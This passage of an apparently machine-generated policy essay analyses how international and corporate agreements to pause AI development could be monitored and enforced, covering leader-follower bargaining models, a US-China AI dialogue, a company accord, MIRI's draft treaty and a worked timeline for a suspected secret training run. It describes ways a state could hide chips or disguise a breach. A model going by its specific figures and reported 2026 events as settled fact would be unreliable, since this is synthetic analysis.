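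If engineers can make them secure, devices that block forbidden work on the chips themselves could go further and stop a breach before anyone needed to respond. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider using such devices to keep AI systems from having particularly threatening capabilities. But even a system without those capabilities could contribute to other research that produced new weapons. The strongest case for hardware limits is therefore that they could delay a breakout, giving the other parties more time, which is what they most need in order to respond.

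### Sharing knowledge with the follower

Secrecy has a drawback if the follower sees no benefit in staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) examines the opposite policy, in which the leader shares knowledge in return for restraint. It compares this policy to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered states help with civilian nuclear energy if they gave up nuclear weapons.

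In the model, two states can research AI. Any discovery may bring one of them to a "transformative" system, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting prize, but nobody knows in advance which discovery will do so. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. After each discovery, it gives the follower one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both race.

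This agreement can hold even though the game ends with a winner, so a decisive final prize does not by itself rule out cooperation. The follower gives up its chance at the prize because it receives useful technology without paying for research, and because fewer accidents happen. The leader keeps sharing because the follower stays close enough to resume the race. Giving the follower money instead would not work as well, because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead to ignore the follower, and the follower would foresee this.

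When ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the final prize is large, cooperation may require a gap between leader and follower that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the agreement works if the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't consider it enough of a threat to share anything.

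Stafford and Trager report that such agreements do not need perfect monitoring. They argue that small-scale cheating may be tolerable and that outsiders could probably see the staff and resources a large secret effort would require. But their agreement only reduces the number of racers to one. It would not slow the leader, and the follower would have to accept that the leader will reach the final prize first.

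### Can the leader promise restraint?

A follower would accept that more easily if it believed the leader would not use its victory to destroy or dominate others. Patell and Guest study whether the United States could credibly promise this to its adversaries. They worry most that a rival that does not believe the promise might attack before the United States gains a decisive advantage.

Governments often make promises believable by putting their reputation at risk. This relies on others being able to punish a broken promise in later dealings. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care what others do, which would weaken its promises as well as the agreement. Penalties that look large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Leaders and their intentions can also change.

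Spending money to show good faith does not help much either. A state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would be just as willing to pay. Patell and Guest see more promise in placing assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its word, though the assets would have to be worth more than it could gain by breaking it.

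The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify the restriction and be sure that the systems would not help build successors that lack it.

A promise can be useful even if it leaves some doubt. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that, if so, the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use the advantage against the rival. The overall danger is 10 per cent. If American reassurances halve the last figure, the danger falls to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to prevent a war. The same reassurances would be much less likely to prevent one if the rival were certain that the United States would gain the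 advantage.

### What decides the question

The objection is right if a lead is decisive, comes faster than anyone can respond, and is reasonably safe for the cheating party to pursue. Gan's payoffs are invented, but they can illustrate how much the objection depends on each condition.

Overtaking a rival is not always decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. The breakout succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps for military purposes, before the leader retakes it. Gan assigns strategic control four times the value of survival without it. If control were worth less than twice as much, and nothing else changed, neither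 country would gain by cheating, even without monitoring.

Danger to a government that cheats could have the same effect. Gan assumes that a lone breakout carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the risk were above 34 per cent, a breakout would be worth less than cooperation, and the game would become the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Each government's choice depends on the risk it believes it is taking. If both put it at 10 per cent, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 32 to 44 per cent, and the agreement would last less than six months. Shared and credible evidence about the dangers of advanced AI could therefore support an agreement as much as better inspections could.

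Too much danger can also weaken the threat that holds an agreement together. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race from the start and 2.3 per cent under a full 36-month pause. With those figures, a country that discovered a breach would at first prefer to keep waiting, so its rival would have no response to fear. After 6.1 months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to join it to become credible. Cooperation would then be possible only until month 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, great danger makes pacing easier, because nothing a firm gets from racing could compensate it for ruin.

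The time available to answer a breach depends on how similar the rivals are. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The two could not begin an agreement at Gan's standard monitoring cost, but they could if that cost were halved.

Two equal rivals have no lead to protect them, so they depend on the distance between the agreed limit and a decisive capability. Gan finds that the agreement cannot hold if covering that distance takes six months of full-speed development. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Negotiators can increase the distance by setting the limit well below a decisive capability, though they cannot choose how dangerous AI is or how much a lead is worth.

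## Complaint and penalty procedures for AI agreements

If breaching an AI agreement can give the violator a lasting lead, the complaint, review and penalty must all happen before it overtakes its rivals. The arrangements governments and companies have made so far contain only parts of such a procedure, and the most detailed proposal is a draft that no government has adopted.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

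On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's confirmation, which is almost identical but keeps the term "AI". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

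The channel covers only part of the complaint step. If American analysts suspected a secret Chinese training run, they would know whom to contact. But the two countries have not agreed on any limit that the run could breach, and the Chinese government would have no stated duty to answer.

The talks have since moved towards safety practice but not towards limits. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government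 has explained how anyone would monitor this (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and they have yet to settle which operations count as major.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held the separate session due by November. China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). An agreed limit on training therefore looks distant.

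A channel like this may also close when the two sides most need it. Since 1998 the American and Chinese armed forces have had an agreement to meet regularly about safety at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that these meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. That twenty-month break was almost three times as long as the 6.89-month response window that a pause needs in Gan's model. Smaller disputes need not stop talks. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen talks, and the two leaders still met. A treaty could limit the damage from a break in meetings by letting its deadlines run even if the accused government doesn't attend.

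### Promises by companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These provide some monitoring and review, but each company mostly checks itself. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and a company that suspects a rival of breaking it might be able to complain to that person. No court can enforce the accord, so the only penalties are embarrassment and political pressure.

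Anthropic once made a stronger promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone is like a party that complies with an agreement while the other breaches it. But the promise is now weakest in a close race, when rivals would most want to rely on it.

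In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said that OpenAI, which he heads, would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such openness would make it easier for rivals to slow down together. How much it helps depends on what evaluators may do with a bad finding. If they can report only to the company's managers, rivals learn nothing. If they can also report to a regulator, they can start a complaint without a competitor having to make the accusation.

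### Why rival firms cannot simply agree

The companies could try to fill the gaps by agreeing on limits and penalties among themselves, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty restrict agreements between competitors that reduce competition. A joint promise to train smaller models or delay releases looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

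Good motives are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not allow the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

The complaint and penalty procedures that make an agreement hold would also add to firms' antitrust risk. To monitor each other and make complaints, firms would have to share information about unreleased products. To penalise an offender, they might jointly refuse to supply it or work with it, which a court could treat as a boycott. The Sugar Institute's refiners, who met to discuss one another's suspected discounts, lost their antitrust case in 1936.

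An independent evaluator could reduce the first problem by collecting each company's data and publishing only whether the company had kept to the limit. The citric acid cartel hired an accounting firm for much the same purpose, so the companies would be wise to get official approval beforehand. In the United States, they could ask the Justice Department how it would view a specific plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve some voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It would be safest for a government to impose the limit and the penalties by law, since the companies would then not need an agreement among themselves. But a national law would not bind foreign rivals, so states would still need to reach an agreement with each other.

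### A draft treaty with deadlines

The most detailed procedure is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council. A technical body would coordinate inspections and pass everything it learned to both governments.

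**Monitoring** would begin with a register of every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Members would submit it within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips and would have to count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since a cheat could otherwise report stolen chips as scrapped. Training runs of more than 10²² FLOP would need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴.

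Any member could make a complaint to another. The accused member would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow for AI.

The draft's weakest part is the **review**. A member can ask for a challenge inspection, and if the council calls for one, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. But the council acts only by consensus, so with two members, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The council also has no deadline for its ruling. For inspections, the draft could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and let them go ahead unless enough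 council members object, which here would mean both.

**Penalties** range from extra monitoring to handing over hardware and calls for sanctions, but an accused council member could block all of these too. It could not stop another state from acting alone. Any member may take what the draft calls protective action if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. This includes cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the member should first try milder measures, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so an attacker on the council could block criticism of its own attack.

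If its two main members have a dispute, the draft therefore provides only for a quick exchange of explanations, after which either side can act alone as it chooses. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, but this seems less likely when the ruling itself has no deadline.

The draft is clearer about restoring compliance. A state that takes protective action must publish its aims and the conditions on which it will stop. It must end the action if the coalition certifies that the banned activity has ceased, if the offender verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or if the acting state decides that the threat is over. The lesser penalties have no such conditions. Members also promise not to retaliate against measured protective action, but a government whose data centres had just been attacked might well ignore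 that promise.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes the same escalating penalties for countries that never joined, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. Members would gain access to shared computing power, while outsiders would lose access to new chips and face import bans on their AI services. Scher and colleagues think outsiders matter because a pause by the United States and China alone would let the next country catch up, probably within a couple of years.

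A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. North Korea needed to give only three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The longer period helps only if the member removes or disables the chips early in that period, because Gan's follower also needs 12 months to overtake the leader at the start of a pause.

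### Plan A and threatened sabotage

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Gan describes the monitoring for the pause: each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent. Gan's summary contains no procedure for complaints or penalties, so he tests only whether a country could respond in time, not how it would decide to respond.

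*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for dominance through AI, and that this prospect can deter such a bid without an agreement. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs and escalate to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

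Unlike the threat to restart a race, this threat can stop the offender without making both sides develop dangerous systems faster. It also works without a treaty, a review or a vote.

The main criticism of sabotage is that a state may not know when to use it. Unlike a nuclear attack, a decisive training run may look like ordinary work until it is nearly finished. A state may act too late if it waits for certainty, or attack an innocent site if it acts on suspicion. It also cannot be sure that it has found every copy of the model and every data centre that could continue the work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which supports sabotage as a last resort, accepts that states may abandon the agreement and race too if they are unsure they can stop a rival's project. Unless the saboteur states its conditions, the target also does not know what it must do to end the attacks.

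The table shows which steps each arrangement fills.

| Arrangement | Monitor | Complain | Review | Penalise | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Blank | A channel, with no stated duty to answer | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| White House accord | Internal controls and auditors | Possibly through a government overseer | Auditors and board committees | Blank | Blank |
| Company commitments | Embedded evaluators | Depends on whom evaluators may tell | Evaluators' own judgement | Blank | Blank |
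| MIRI's draft treaty | Register, inspectors and intelligence | Answer within five days | Inspections that an accused council member can block | Sanctions, loss of chips, force | Defined only for protective action |
| Plan A, in Gan's summary | Declarations, audits and open research | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Threatened sabotage | Espionage | Blank | Each state decides for itself | Sabotage | Blank |

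### One suspected breach

A worked example shows how long a complete procedure might take. The deadlines for B's answer and for access to the site come from the draft treaty, and the others are illustrative.

Suppose A, the leader, and B, the follower, have agreed to pause all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In month 6 of the pause, A's satellites photograph large chillers next to a warehouse that is not in B's register.

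| Step | Decision | Time limit | Weeks since the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A decides whether to complain | 1 week | 1 |
| Complain | A accepts B's explanation or asks for an inspection | 1 week | 2 |
| Review | A panel finds a breach, no breach or a refusal of access | 5 weeks | 7 |
| Penalise | A chooses its response | 2 weeks | 9 |
| Respond | A gets its own training running again | 8 weeks | 17 |
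| Restore | The panel checks whether B has met its conditions | Every 30 days | – |

In the first week, A's analysts estimate the building's power use at 10 megawatts. That is enough for 10,000 H100s, but a cryptocurrency mine could use as much. A files a complaint that names the building and says that counting the machines inside would settle the matter.

B acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and replies within five days that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. A is unconvinced and requests an inspection, which B cannot veto. Inspectors enter within 24 hours. They count the machines, check serial numbers against the register and trace the network cables.

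The inspectors find 10,000 unregistered AI chips on a fast network. A site of that size could exceed the limit in about three days. If they had found only mining equipment, the panel would have published that finding, A would have paid for the inspection, and the case would have ended by week 7. If B had refused access, the panel would have recorded the refusal, and A could have treated it as a breach of the duty to admit inspectors.

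A now has two weeks to choose a response. It could demand the chips and accept closer monitoring of B, or resume its own training. It announces that it will resume unless B gives up the chips. If B refuses, A's engineers need another eight weeks to recall staff, move chips from other work and start training.

B gives way in week 12 and hands over the chips. But the inspectors cannot show that B has deleted every copy of its new model, and B's researchers still know what they learned. If both sides resumed the pause now, B would keep part of what it gained. A could therefore train for as long as B did, under inspection, while B stays paused. Once A has finished and the panel has completed one clean 30-day check of B, both return to the original terms. This is the payback penalty from the theory of repeated games. But it also moves a second country past the limit, so if training beyond the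 limit is itself dangerous, A would do better to take its compensation in chips or money.

### What four months of procedure costs

A responds 17 weeks, or close to four months, after the alarm. Gan adds a delay like this to the critical window of 6.89 months, so the agreement holds only if the follower needs at least 10.89 months to catch up.

If the catch-up time falls linearly from 12 months at the start of the pause to 10.25 months in month 6, cooperation ends at about month 4 instead of month 18.9. B's breach in month 6 would then have come after the procedure had stopped deterring B, even though the procedure worked as planned.

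In the table below, the dates for delays of up to two months are Gan's, and those for three and four months are straight-line estimates from his figures.

| Delay between finding and response | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| 1 month | 7.89 | month 14.8 |
| 2 months | 8.89 | month 10.9 |
| 3 months | 9.89 | about month 7 |
| 4 months | 10.89 | about month 4 |
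| More than 5.1 months | More than 12 | never |

Cheaper monitoring would make up for much of the delay. If it cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and an agreement with a four-month procedure could last until about month 17. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the whole procedure would have to take less than a month even with the cheaper monitoring.

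These figures leave out false alarms, so every week of review looks like a pure loss. Suppose honest conduct produces a credible alarm once every ten months on average. If every such alarm ended the agreement, a 36-month pause would have a 97 per cent chance of ending early by mistake. A review that rejected nine in ten of these false alarms would cut that chance to 30 per cent. If A sabotaged a site after every credible alarm, without waiting for review, it would attack an honest B three or four times on average during the pause.

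The procedure therefore cannot simply drop the review. It can, however, take steps that are cheap to reverse before the review is over.

### Stopping the suspected work first

The agreement could require B to shut down the suspected site at the end of week 2, as soon as A rejected B's explanation. Inspectors would seal the power and network connections until the panel ruled. If this stopped the breach, the effective delay would be two weeks instead of four months, and on Gan's figures cooperation could last until about month 17.

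An honest country would then lose the use of the site for five weeks after a false alarm. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million. If the chips last four years, five idle weeks waste about $7.5 million. With one false alarm every ten months, the losses would total about $27 million over a three-year pause. This leaves out the harm to customers, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the damage from a renewed race.

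There is a greater risk that A would use complaints to disrupt B's lawful work. The agreement could make A compensate B when the panel clears B, and could cap the number of shutdowns. The draft treaty already limits challenge inspections in each country to 20 a year. A shutdown is less likely than an attack to provoke a crisis, because B carries it out itself and can reverse it in a day.

Its weakness is that B may have other sites. B might close the one A found to look innocent and continue the programme elsewhere, so A would still need to be ready to respond.

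### Preparing while the review continues

A could start preparing in week 2 instead of waiting for the ruling. The eight weeks of preparation would then overlap with the review and the decision, and A could resume training in week 10. This would cut the delay to about 2.3 months and let the agreement last until about month 10.

Most alarms would then lead A to recall staff and reserve chips needlessly. A could probably bear these costs, but the preparations look much like a breach. B might respond with preparations of its own, and each side could treat the other's precautions as evidence of a breakout. A leader that is ready to restart can also break the agreement more quickly, which leaves B less time to respond.

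The parties could reduce this danger by listing the permitted preparations in advance. For example, A might be allowed to recall staff and set chips aside while B's inspectors confirmed that no training had begun. If the panel cleared B, A would have a fixed time to stand down. Inspection makes preparation slower, but secret preparation would probably defeat the purpose of the agreement.

### Limits that take effect automatically

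Some measures need no decision by either government. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can lower the training limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer. This is useful when a discovery makes small training runs more powerful, because the head can tighten the limit for everyone without accusing any country. But a false alarm stops lawful training in every member country. Lowering the limit also does little about a hidden site, whose owner is already ignoring it.

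Devices on the chips could act more selectively. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that let a chip keep running only while several countries approve. They also suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. For registered chips, either device could almost eliminate the delay. But governments would first need secure hardware, which Scher and colleagues think could take another two to five years.

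Such devices also make mistakes much more harmful. A false reading or a faulty lock could shut down chips that banks and hospitals rely on. During a military crisis, each side would fear that the other might use its switch as a weapon, and so might use its own first. A lock that blocks only large training runs and lifts after 30 days unless the panel renews it would be much safer than a permanent switch. Neither device would affect chips that B had hidden.

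A deadline can also take effect automatically without new hardware. If the panel had not ruled by week 7, A could gain the right to resume training at a limited scale until the panel ruled. B would then gain nothing by obstructing the inspectors, much as Iran's supporters could not use a veto to stop the return of UN sanctions. But A might then benefit from delay, so the panel would have to control the timetable and be able to extend the deadline if A caused the delay.

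### Keeping graded penalties for minor breaches

Breaches that bring no decisive advantage don't require such haste. If a company updates its register late or moves a few chips without permission, the other side can wait for a full explanation. A warning might come first, then extra inspections, and then a temporary cut in the number of chips the country may use. False alarms do little harm at this level, and neither government has much reason to escalate.

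A party could disguise a large breach as a series of small ones. B could report 250 chips missing every three months, each time with a plausible excuse, and have 1,000 after a year. These chips would be almost harmless under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ they could complete a forbidden run in a month. The agreement should therefore count missing chips cumulatively. Once the total is enough to break the limit within a few months, the case should move to the faster procedure, which includes an immediate shutdown of suspected sites.
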